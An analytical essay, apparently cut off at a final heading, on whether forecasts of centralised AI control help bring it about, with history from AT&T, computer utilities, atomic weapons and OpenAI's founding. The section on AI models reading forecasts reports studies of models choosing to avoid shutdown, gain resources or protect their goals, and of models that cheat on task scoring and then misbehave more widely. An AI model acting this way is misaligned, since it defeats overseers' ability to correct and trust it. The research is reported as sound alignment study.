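With this penalty, the same thing happens for any straight-line f whose accurate forecast is 0.5 and whose slope is between a half and 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains a more general example in which updating leads reliably to a stable model with the highest expected error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that other scoring methods have this problem too. Standard rules for rewarding forecasters encourage honesty when forecasts can't influence events, but when they can, the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

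Even if no forecaster is scheming, publications and employers that promote people with good scores may end up favoring those who make bold predictions in self-fulfilling areas. The score also gives forecasters no reason to prefer one bold prediction over the opposite one. In the example, publishing 0 and publishing 1 earn the same score, but central control is four times as likely when the forecast is 1.

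A forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether the outcome it leads to is good for other people. In the tipping example, 0.1 and 0.9 are both stable, and both give the forecaster an average loss of 0.09. A forecaster judged by accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer either, though someone who fears central control would care a great deal which one the world reached. Better forecasting methods don't remove this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a forecasting method will reach performative stability if its average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A large class of good learning methods meets this condition, but the stable point they reach may not be desirable.

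The mathematics fits loans and traffic better than it fits central control. A bank sees thousands of borrowers repay or default, so it can estimate how they react. Central control of AI may happen only once, if at all, and forecasters will never observe f(q) itself. Until then, they can only watch for signs such as new laws, mergers or investments, and guess how much each one changes the odds. The theory is still useful for ruling out bad inferences, such as the idea that a forecast must have been harmless if it keeps coming true.

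### How belief changes what people do

The curve f adds up the reactions of many different people. A forecast of central control could affect those reactions through at least five channels, most of which can make central control either more or less likely.

A forecast of central control can set off a race, which mostly makes central control more likely. A developer or government that expects one winner has a reason to try to win, or at least to stop a rival from winning. In a mid-2025 interview, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the journalist Jasmine Sun asked Daniel Kokotajlo whether *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote, might be self-fulfilling. He worried that companies would use it to justify cutting corners on safety, with arguments like "But China!" Racing raises the chance of central control if one competitor gets far ahead, or if a government merges its developers to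 go faster. If the rivals stay level, though, racing keeps several developers at the frontier and may delay central control.

Predictions of central control probably also make it more likely by influencing investment. Kokotajlo expected companies to put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors. People who think that only a few developers will survive have good reason to fund the current leaders, and that funding makes it harder for anyone else to pay for a frontier model. But the prospect of an enormous prize can also tempt rich outsiders to enter. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether investors think the winners are already known.

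Policy responses to a forecast can make central control less likely or more likely. Officials who read that a company may soon dominate AI could reduce the chance of it by funding public compute or giving users the right to move their data. They could also decide that if somebody is going to control AI, it should be the state. An official who mainly fears a foreign rival is more likely to choose a central project than one who mainly fears a domestic monopoly, even if both believe the same forecast.

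Resignation bends f upwards, and near-certain forecasts probably cause the most resignation. People who think the outcome is settled have little reason to campaign, vote on the issue or build an alternative. Resignation also spreads, because a campaign that has lost half its members is less worth joining. This is tracker behaviour, so it could make the curve steep enough to tip.

Organised resistance bends f downwards, provided that people have enough power to obstruct what they oppose and believe that central control is likely enough to worry about but still preventable. Kokotajlo defends publishing alarming forecasts on these grounds. He compares society to a bus heading for a cliff and says he would feel silly keeping quiet for fear that the driver would accelerate, when the best hope is that the driver will brake. He calls the worry that a warning could backfire serious and says it keeps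 him up at night a bit, but he thinks companies would have found another justification for what they already wanted to do. In terms of the graph, he expects companies' reactions to give f a very slight upward slope and everybody else's to give it a steeper downward one.

If people resist central control when a forecast calls it likely but give up when a forecast calls it almost certain, the curve could first fall and then rise. Suppose that f follows the self-defeating line, 0.8 − 0.6q, until the forecast reaches 0.8. Above that, people start to give up, and from 0.9 onwards the chance stays at 0.95. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.95 would then both be accurate and stable.

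If people behave like that, a warning that gives central control, say, a 60% chance would help prevent it, while a claim that it is inevitable would help bring it about. This is a guess about psychology, however, and some people do fight for causes they expect to lose.

### When AI models read the forecasts

Forecasts about AI might help cause what they predict through model training, a route that forecasts about banks and elections didn't have until recently. Developers train models on internet text, which includes predictions of how AI will behave, and models might learn to behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

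*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the first controlled study of the idea. The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most material about AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. One of these models got documents in which AI systems misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other got documents in which they behaved well.

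The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a safe choice and a harmful one that would help an AI to gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. One scenario came from a passage in *AI 2027* about an AI that designs its own successor. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. These are the shares of harmful choices before the models had any training as assistants:

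| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories about misbehaving AI made the model worse, but only by six points, and only on questions that resembled the stories. The researchers trained each model just once, so some of that gap could be chance. The large gap between models trained on ordinary and filtered text is better evidence that existing writing about AI matters. But the filter removed all kinds of discussion of AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from gloomy predictions. Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

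The results changed again after the models were trained further to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about misbehaviour now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour early in training may make it easier to train that behaviour away later. If so, a large amount of alarming text about AI could slightly improve how the finished assistant behaves.

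They also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of initial training gave most of the benefit. The models trained on good examples lost two to four points on average across seven tests of general ability. A developer worried about what its model had read could therefore address it late in training with fairly little loss of ability. However, the models were far smaller than frontier ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from working for hours as an agent with real tools.

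Evidence from more realistic training supports the same conclusion. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models that had learned to cheat on the scoring of their tasks and then also misbehaved in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. Training on documents about cheating seems to have affected what a model inferred about itself when it cheated.

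Kokotajlo was impatient with the worry about training text when Sun raised it. He said that if a company's AI would take over because it had read stories about takeovers, the company was building it the wrong way, and something else would probably go wrong. He compared the situation to a Moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't get on that rocket. Likewise, he would remove *AI 2027* from the training data but still distrust the model.

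This is sound advice to a developer but a less convincing defence of publishing, because companies may release unsound systems anyway, and then the amount of text about dangerous AI in the training data matters. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones, so writers could go on describing dangers and developers could balance the text afterwards. A single essay is also a tiny amount of text compared with the roughly 2,800 artificial documents that the researchers wrote for each question and each kind of behaviour.

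The experiments don't test whether forecasts of central control are self-fulfilling. The documents described how AI systems behaved, and the questions measured whether a model would deceive people or seize power for itself. But central control can also come about through obedient models. A model trained on many predictions of an AI monopoly might repeat them to its users, but that would not by itself cause two developers to merge or an antitrust case to be dropped. To test whether forecasts of central control are self-fulfilling, researchers would have to change what investors, officials or voters expect and then compare what they do.

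## What became of earlier forecasts of central control

Nobody has tested by experiment whether predictions of central control help bring it about, and history offers only rough evidence. Americans expected central control of the telephone in the 1900s, atomic weapons after 1945 and computers in the 1960s. For each forecast, one can ask who believed it, what they did, and whether the outcome would have changed if they had believed something else, which is Biggs's test.

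### The telephone monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. By 1907 they had about half of America's telephones, and the Bell System (AT&T and the local companies it controlled) had the rest. Bell's average return on investment fell from 46% in the late 1800s to 8% in 1906, according to *Unnatural Monopoly* (Thierer, 1994). But the rival systems usually didn't connect, so many businesses paid for two telephones to reach customers of both.

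Theodore Vail, who returned as AT&T's president in 1907, argued in the company's annual reports that the country needed a single telephone system. The reports went to thousands of newspapers. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) breaks Vail's argument into four parts. A telephone is worth more when it reaches more people. Reaching everybody requires central management, because separate companies won't coordinate their equipment. Rival exchanges can't truly compete, since each offers a different list of people to call. The government should therefore accept a monopoly and regulate its prices.

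This was advocacy by the company that stood to own the monopoly, and some of it seems to conflict with the evidence. AT&T said in its 1909 report that competition had no effect on Bell's revenue, but Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* (2010) finds that Bell's revenue per telephone had fallen by about half after inflation, probably because of price cuts.

Mueller thinks public opinion on telephone competition was almost evenly divided in 1907. Business associations in New York, New Orleans and Chicago objected to paying for two telephone services. The independent companies replied that customers got far more for their money. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 subscribers. After a second company arrived, it could take both services for $94 and reach 21,000. But by 1921 a Senate committee was calling the telephone "a natural monopoly".

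AT&T acted on Vail's argument by buying rivals, which brought it into conflict with antitrust officials. In December 1913 its vice president Nathan Kingsbury settled the dispute with a letter to the attorney general, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents use its long-distance lines. The last promise did little to help the independents. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* notes that it covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart and that each call carried an extra ten-cent charge. Bell's own customers still couldn't call the independents.

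Officials also let companies get around the ban on purchases by swapping territory. In western New York, Bell took over Buffalo while the independents got Rochester and Jamestown, so all three cities lost their competition but the national totals hardly changed. The federal government ran the telephone system for a year from the end of July 1918. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 allowed mergers with the approval of a federal regulator, which had granted 271 of 274 requests by 1934. Bell's share rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939.

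Historians disagree about whether the law created the telephone monopoly that officials called natural. Thierer, who later opposed government control of AI on similar grounds, thinks it did. He points to state regulators who refused to let companies build lines where another company already operated. He also blames the Kingsbury Commitment for encouraging companies to trade monopolies instead of competing.

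Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, agree that the monopoly wasn't natural but defend the Commitment on the grounds that Bell's purchases dropped sharply for about three years after it. They put much of the blame for the monopoly on Albert Burleson, the postmaster general who ran the telephones during the government takeover and pushed companies to merge. Bell's purchases jumped in 1918.

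Janson and Yoo also have good evidence against economies of scale. An operator at a switchboard could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive cables between them. Data from 1916 show that larger companies spent more per telephone than smaller ones. They doubt that Bell's national size attracted many customers, since nearly all calls were local and the independents led in much of the Midwest.

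Mueller's account is less favourable to competition. In Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers as its rival, customers were drifting to Bell before any merger, although the independent had lower rates and modern automatic switching. In Jamestown, where the independent was larger, customers were drifting to it instead. Kentucky's voters approved telephone mergers in 1917, with 63% in favour. Many users did want one system, and they didn't get the idea from Burleson.

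People could want to call everyone without wanting a single company, because competing companies can connect their networks, as they do now. In Los Angeles, this was at first the most popular remedy. Mueller finds that both companies there were sound and could have gone on competing indefinitely at reasonable rates. Vail argued as if calling everyone required a single company, and regulators accepted this. In Ohio, the utilities commission turned away a new company that offered lower rates and had the village government's support.

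The forecast therefore probably contributed to the monopoly, mainly through regulators. Once they had decided that competition couldn't last, they stopped new companies from entering, so nobody could observe whether it would have. Some towns would surely have ended up with one system anyway, but it is much harder to explain why a single company controlled most of the country's telephones until 1984 without the belief that telephone service had to be a monopoly.

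### Computers as a public utility

In 1953 Herbert Grosch, an American computer scientist, proposed that bigger computers were better value. In the wording quoted in The Shape of Code's *early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), a calculation becomes ten times cheaper only on a machine that is a hundred times as fast. If C is a computer's cost and P its speed, Grosch's law is

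P = kC²

where k is a constant for a given period. A computer that costs ten times as much does a hundred times as many calculations, so each costs a tenth as much. A hundred companies that each bought a $100,000 machine would spend $10 million. One machine as fast as all of them together would cost $1 million. Data on computers from 1953 to 1961 come close to this relationship.

If the law held, it made sense for many customers to share a giant computer over telephone lines, much as households share a power station. Martin Greenberger (1964), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked through the comparison with electricity in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article for The Atlantic. He wasn't sure whether these "information utilities" would be regulated monopolies or private companies. If they were private, he expected "one or two firms of giant proportions"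 to dominate.

Time magazine shared this expectation in the 1960s, foreseeing "a sort of public utility of information" after describing an MIT system with some 400 users. The management writer Peter Drucker also predicted in 1967 that in 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant (Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016)).

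Believers in the computer utility invested substantial money in it. MIT, General Electric and AT&T's Bell Labs spent years developing Multics, an operating system for such a utility. Bell Labs withdrew in 1969, and two of its programmers went on to write Unix, a simpler system, on a much smaller machine. Other companies rented out computer time by telephone, some of them profitably. One difficulty, which Greenberger had noticed in 1964, was that dividing a computer among many users could raise the real cost to several times the simple estimate. He expected better machines to fix this.

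Some people disliked the forecast enough to work against it. *All Watched Over* describes the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who loved technology but associated large computers with the military and big business. They wanted small, cheap machines that could spread power around, and their movement led to the Apple II, one of the first successful personal computers.

This forecast was probably not self-defeating. The hobbyists needed microprocessors, which put a computer's central circuits on one chip, and Intel had developed its first one for a Japanese calculator company. Once such chips were cheap, somebody would probably have sold small computers even if no hobbyist had worried about IBM. The hobbyists may have made personal computers arrive sooner, and they influenced what the machines were like.

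The forecast failed mostly because its economic premise stopped being true. *Economies of scale in computing* found that by the 1980s, a dollar bought about as much computing power in a small machine as in a large one. According to *Grosch's law re-revisited*, the law seemed to hold among computers of a similar class but not between classes. A company choosing between two mainframes might still do better with the bigger one, but that was no reason to choose a mainframe over a room full of desktop computers. By 1987, when Drucker's 20 years were up, large companies had computers all over their offices.

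Computing then became partly centralized again. *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* predicted that by 2010 a single cluster of millions of processors would fill a building. Amazon began renting out computing by the hour in 2006, and by 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 60% of the world's spending on rented cloud infrastructure. Greenberger's forecast looked implausible in 1990 but looks fairly good now, although he didn't foresee that customers would also carry powerful computers in their pockets. Barak, who compares today's AI with mainframes, notes that AI systems are still getting bigger.

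Whether the computing forecast was right depends on when one checks it. Drucker gave a date and was clearly wrong. Greenberger predicted one or two giant firms without saying when, so one could defend his forecast by checking it 50 years later and accepting three firms as close enough.

### World government or atomic war

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many scientists and writers thought atomic weapons had to come under a single authority or they would destroy civilisation. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1946 that only an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force could prevent great wars permanently. Albert Einstein also campaigned for world government. Some Americans preferred to rely on their country's monopoly on the bomb, which they expected to last. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought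 the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build one.

The US government acted on both beliefs at once. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous parts of atomic production, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan never took effect.

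That August, Congress passed a law that cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain, a partner in the wartime project. Britain decided five months later to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The American monopoly had already ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with a lot of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

The forecast of world government led to a serious offer but very little trust. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the offer, so a more generous plan might also have failed. The belief in a lasting monopoly was probably somewhat self-defeating. It gave American officials less reason to compromise, and the secrecy meant to protect the monopoly gave Britain a reason to stop depending on the United States.

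Neither world government nor nuclear war has followed. That is strong evidence against anybody who thought war was nearly certain within a decade or two, but much weaker evidence against a smaller, steady danger. Suppose the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet test. The chance of getting through 77 years would then be

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46

which means that surviving this long would be about as likely as a coin landing heads. At 3% a year it would be about 10%. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds that it would have ended in war at between one in three and even. People who say that the world managed without central control are right about the outcome, but they can't tell how much of it was luck.

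### Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy forecast the spread of nuclear weapons rather than central control of them. He said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 "unless we are successful" in limiting their number.

His successors took the danger seriously. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus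 and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The forecast looks self-defeating, since officials believed it, acted on it, and the outcome didn't happen. But Kennedy's warning may not deserve much of the credit, because the UN General Assembly had already called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961. The forecast may also have been too high from the start, because it is easier to count the countries that could build a bomb than the ones that want to. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan started working towards a bomb, and American pressure did more to stop them than their signatures on the treaty.

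Fear of proliferation, which Kennedy shared with many officials, probably made a substantial difference, and his expressing it in public probably made a small one. The phrase "unless we are successful" also helped, because it implied that the outcome depended on what people did and so gave nobody a reason to give up. A flat prediction of 20 nuclear states might have persuaded a few more governments that they should not be the last to get nuclear weapons.

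### Races against rivals who weren't racing

The Manhattan Project began with a forecast about a possible German monopoly on atomic weapons. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard had opposed making such weapons, but he feared what Hitler would do if only Germany had one. The fear was reasonable, because German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom.

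Germany then decided against a crash programme. Its physicists expected to need three or four years, which seemed too long to affect the war, and the army needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Something similar happened in the late 1950s. In November 1957, a month after the launch of the first Sputnik satellite, the Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in long-range missiles. According to secret estimates, the Soviets would have several hundred within a few years. The United States rushed to close this "missile gap".

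| What Americans feared | What they did | When the rival held back | When word reached the Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A German atomic bomb | Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941 | June 1942 | Autumn 1944, for at least one scientist |
| A large Soviet missile force | Crash programme after November 1957 | 1958 | June 1961 |

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after a British colleague told him there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign over this, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. The project continued, costing 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, and the United States dropped the bombs it built on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

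The 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet long-range missiles at four, against about 40 American ones. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning them out like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg had worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Air Force. He later concluded that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on an illusory threat and made the real threats worse. The secret reports he studied had misled him, since nearly all of them were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The United States didn't slow its missile programme when the truth came out, and in the mid-1960s the Soviets began a large build-up of their own.

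The most relevant earlier forecast of central control is the American expectation that Germany would gain a monopoly on the atomic bomb. In trying to prevent this, the United States created its own monopoly, which lasted four years. Germany had already dropped out for its own reasons, so the American effort did not stop it. But the forecast was in one sense self-fulfilling, since a single country did end up in control.

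Roosevelt can't fairly be blamed for his decision, though. He approved the programme eight months before Germany decided against one, so even with perfect intelligence he couldn't have known in 1941 that there would be no race. A stronger criticism is that after 1942 nobody seems to have tried very hard to find out. Forecasts can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Groves expected the Soviet Union to take 20 years to build a bomb, and it took four. Anybody who used his estimate to argue that there was no hurry would have been just as mistaken as the people who believed in the missile gap.

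Today's calls for an AI Manhattan Project depend on a similar belief about China. The small gap between Chinese and American models shows that China is competing, but not that Beijing is making an all-out push for dominance. Outsiders could look for signs of one, such as enormous new data centres, unusual chip purchases, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Secrecy makes these signs harder to detect, and in both earlier cases it also kept the people who knew better from correcting everyone else.

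### How far the comparison with AI goes

Three of these cases began with forecasts of central control, and only the telephone forecast came true for long. Three cases are too few to show how often such forecasts come true. Even a random sample of three with one success would give a 95% interval for the true rate of about 1% to 91%, and these three are not a random sample. People still discuss AT&T because it became a monopoly and the personal computer because it disrupted one, and they have mostly forgotten forecasts that failed without a conflict. Studying railways, electricity, radio or internet search would have led to different conclusions.

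These cases can't give a probability for AI, but they are useful against arguments that claim to settle the question in advance. Grosch's law described a regularity measured on real machines, yet within about 25 years it was a poor guide to who would own computers. The high cost of training frontier models could stop mattering in the same way, or it could keep mattering for much longer. A monopoly's long life also doesn't prove that it was natural, since regulators protected AT&T's for decades.

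Some of the differences between AI and these earlier technologies make central control of AI look more likely than these cases would suggest. AI already does a good part of the work of improving AI, whereas a telephone exchange couldn't design a better one. Other differences make central control look less likely. Telephone users all had to be reachable on one network, but two colleagues can use different AI models and still send each other the results. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to keeping AI in few hands, because enriched uranium is hard to make, while AI models can be downloaded.

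The Ohio commission may be the most relevant precedent for a government considering licences for AI developers. If officials approve only a few companies because they believe only a few can succeed, the market will soon look as though they were right. Mueller could check the belief about telephones because the commission had recorded the companies it rejected, along with their prices and supporters. An AI regulator could publish the same information about every developer it rejects.

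## Whether forecasts about AI have changed what developers and governments did

Company founders, investors and an American vice-president have all read forecasts about AI. Evidence that a forecast caused something they did must show that they knew about the forecast, gave it as a reason, and would probably have acted otherwise without it. The last condition, which is Biggs's test applied to a single decision, is the hardest to establish because people who cite a forecast usually have other reasons too. Messages from the time are better evidence than testimony years later, when people know how things turned out and may have money at stake.

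Forecasts of central control could make it more or less likely, depending on how people respond. Someone who fears it might try to take control first, spread control among more people, or move faster than whoever seems to be winning.

### OpenAI's founders and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

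A month later Altman wrote that the "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. In the same email he proposed a five-person board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Although the plan was meant to keep one company from controlling AI, these five would decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what was good for the world.

Both men knew the published warnings. Musk had recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which discusses how the first project to build superintelligent AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and Altman had praised it on his blog. But the emails are mostly about one rival, DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder,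 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". In April he wrote that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI.

So the founders knew the forecast and gave it as a reason at the time, but it is less clear that they would have acted differently without it. Fortune (2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of favouring humans over digital life. Musk was suing OpenAI when he gave this account, so it should be treated with caution. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also argued that AI would be safe only if it were not controlled by people trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company is for-profit.

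Altman and the researchers also had other reasons to build AI, and some of them would probably have started a laboratory anyway. Musk's money is easier to attribute to the fear of Google. In November 2015 he insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. Without that fear, OpenAI would probably have started smaller or later.

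OpenAI's launch sped up competition at once. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined. In a later email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. He also listed what other companies were paying researchers, so that OpenAI could decide how far to match them.

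OpenAI's founders may also have exaggerated the danger of a monopoly. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. Google was far ahead, but Facebook was already a large competitor.

### The quarrel over who would control OpenAI

By then OpenAI needed much more money. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and Sutskever estimated that, as a result, a cluster had to be 10 to 100 times larger to be competitive. He, Brockman and Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it.

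In a post about the dispute, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the role of chief executive and "absolute control". In his own, more moderate email, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly and he would end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so its summary deserves some caution.

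On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman backed out. They wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

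This is the best-supported case of a forecast changing a decision about AI. Sutskever and Brockman had come close to accepting Musk's terms. They wrote that they had changed their minds the day before, while considering a final commitment, mainly because of the danger of one-person control. They also complained about a plan to buy a chip company through Tesla, and told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement either. But it is hard to see why they would have stopped then if they hadn't taken the possibility of an AGI dictatorship seriously.

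In January 2018 Musk warned that without dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". He wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla, and he left in February when its staff refused. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and told it to raise billions of dollars a year. OpenAI announced a capped-profit company in March 2019. Its resources did change dramatically, so what followed didn't refute Musk's forecast. He deserves little credit for the change, because Altman was already working on ways to raise the money.

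Fear of Google better explains why OpenAI's founders wanted to create a rival than why that rival came to depend on Microsoft. WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) describes trial evidence that the cost of computing limited OpenAI's options. Microsoft had its own reason to pay, since it wanted a way to compete with Google in AI research.

The fear that one company would control AI helped spread control of frontier AI, though not very far. It helped create OpenAI, then Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and xAI, which Musk started in 2023. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that these events had sped AI up, "which wasn't really my intention", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

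The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. In the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University calls the case a reminder of how much AI's future still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures". Most of these figures now run competing companies, but the public has gained little say in AI's future.

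### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, forecast a much more centralised outcome. In the summary that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduces, he expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his view of how fast AI would advance.

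In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim about a government AGI project is "not normative, but descriptive". Yet just before that sentence he writes five times that "we will need the government", for tasks that range from managing safety to winning a race against authoritarian powers. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes him as both calling for a Manhattan Project and expecting one, which seems right.

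Critics object that the forecast was performative, meaning it helped create the situation it claimed to describe. The objection draws on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In this theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something, such as a nation, and the relevant audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that normal politics wouldn't allow.

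The number of deaths doesn't determine which issues get this treatment. If pollution from a power station killed ten people a year across the border, almost nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the station. But if a missile killed five people there, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten cases of possible threats to humanity, including the control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and AI. In each case, some people described a danger to humanity that called for restraint by all countries, while others described a danger to their nation that called for strength against rivals. Sears found that when the second view prevailed, the great powers failed to deal with the common danger. In 1946, for example, fear of losing an arms race outweighed fear of the weapons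 themselves. The great powers dealt better with the ozone hole and, to some extent, with nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

Aschenbrenner's essays mostly treat AGI as a national security issue. They mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of their seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to everyone. If officials accepted this view, they would find it hard to slow down later, even with a large lead. A country that thinks its survival depends on winning may also keep racing after its rival has dropped out, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

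In Aschenbrenner's account, building superintelligence could cost so much that only a few actors could afford it. The critics also argue that if it required a vast government programme, governments could avoid it for some time by not funding it. But a government that already saw AI as a matter of national survival would fund it, so persuading a government to see AI that way could remove the main obstacle.

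Sears's cases don't prove that descriptions decide what governments do. The ozone hole was an easier problem than atomic bombs, because industry could replace the chemicals responsible and no army needed them, whereas the bombs gave their owners a military advantage. Governments may describe a problem in national terms when they already have strong reasons to compete, in which case those reasons explain both the description and the race. Counting words shows what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not whether it changed what anyone in power did.

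Aschenbrenner's best defence is that others expected a government project before he did. In July 2017, seven years before his essay, Musk forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI, and Brockman replied with a three-stage plan for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". Brockman seems to have reached the idea of a government project from similar facts about cost and foreign rivals.

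In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays. The timing is consistent with his having influenced it, but the commission's job was to study competition with China, so it had its own reasons to recommend a race. By December 2026 the government had more say over private developers but had not started a central project. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. If it does, the best evidence that he influenced the decision would be internal documents, written before it was made, in which officials gave his argument as a reason.

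### What AI 2027 has changed

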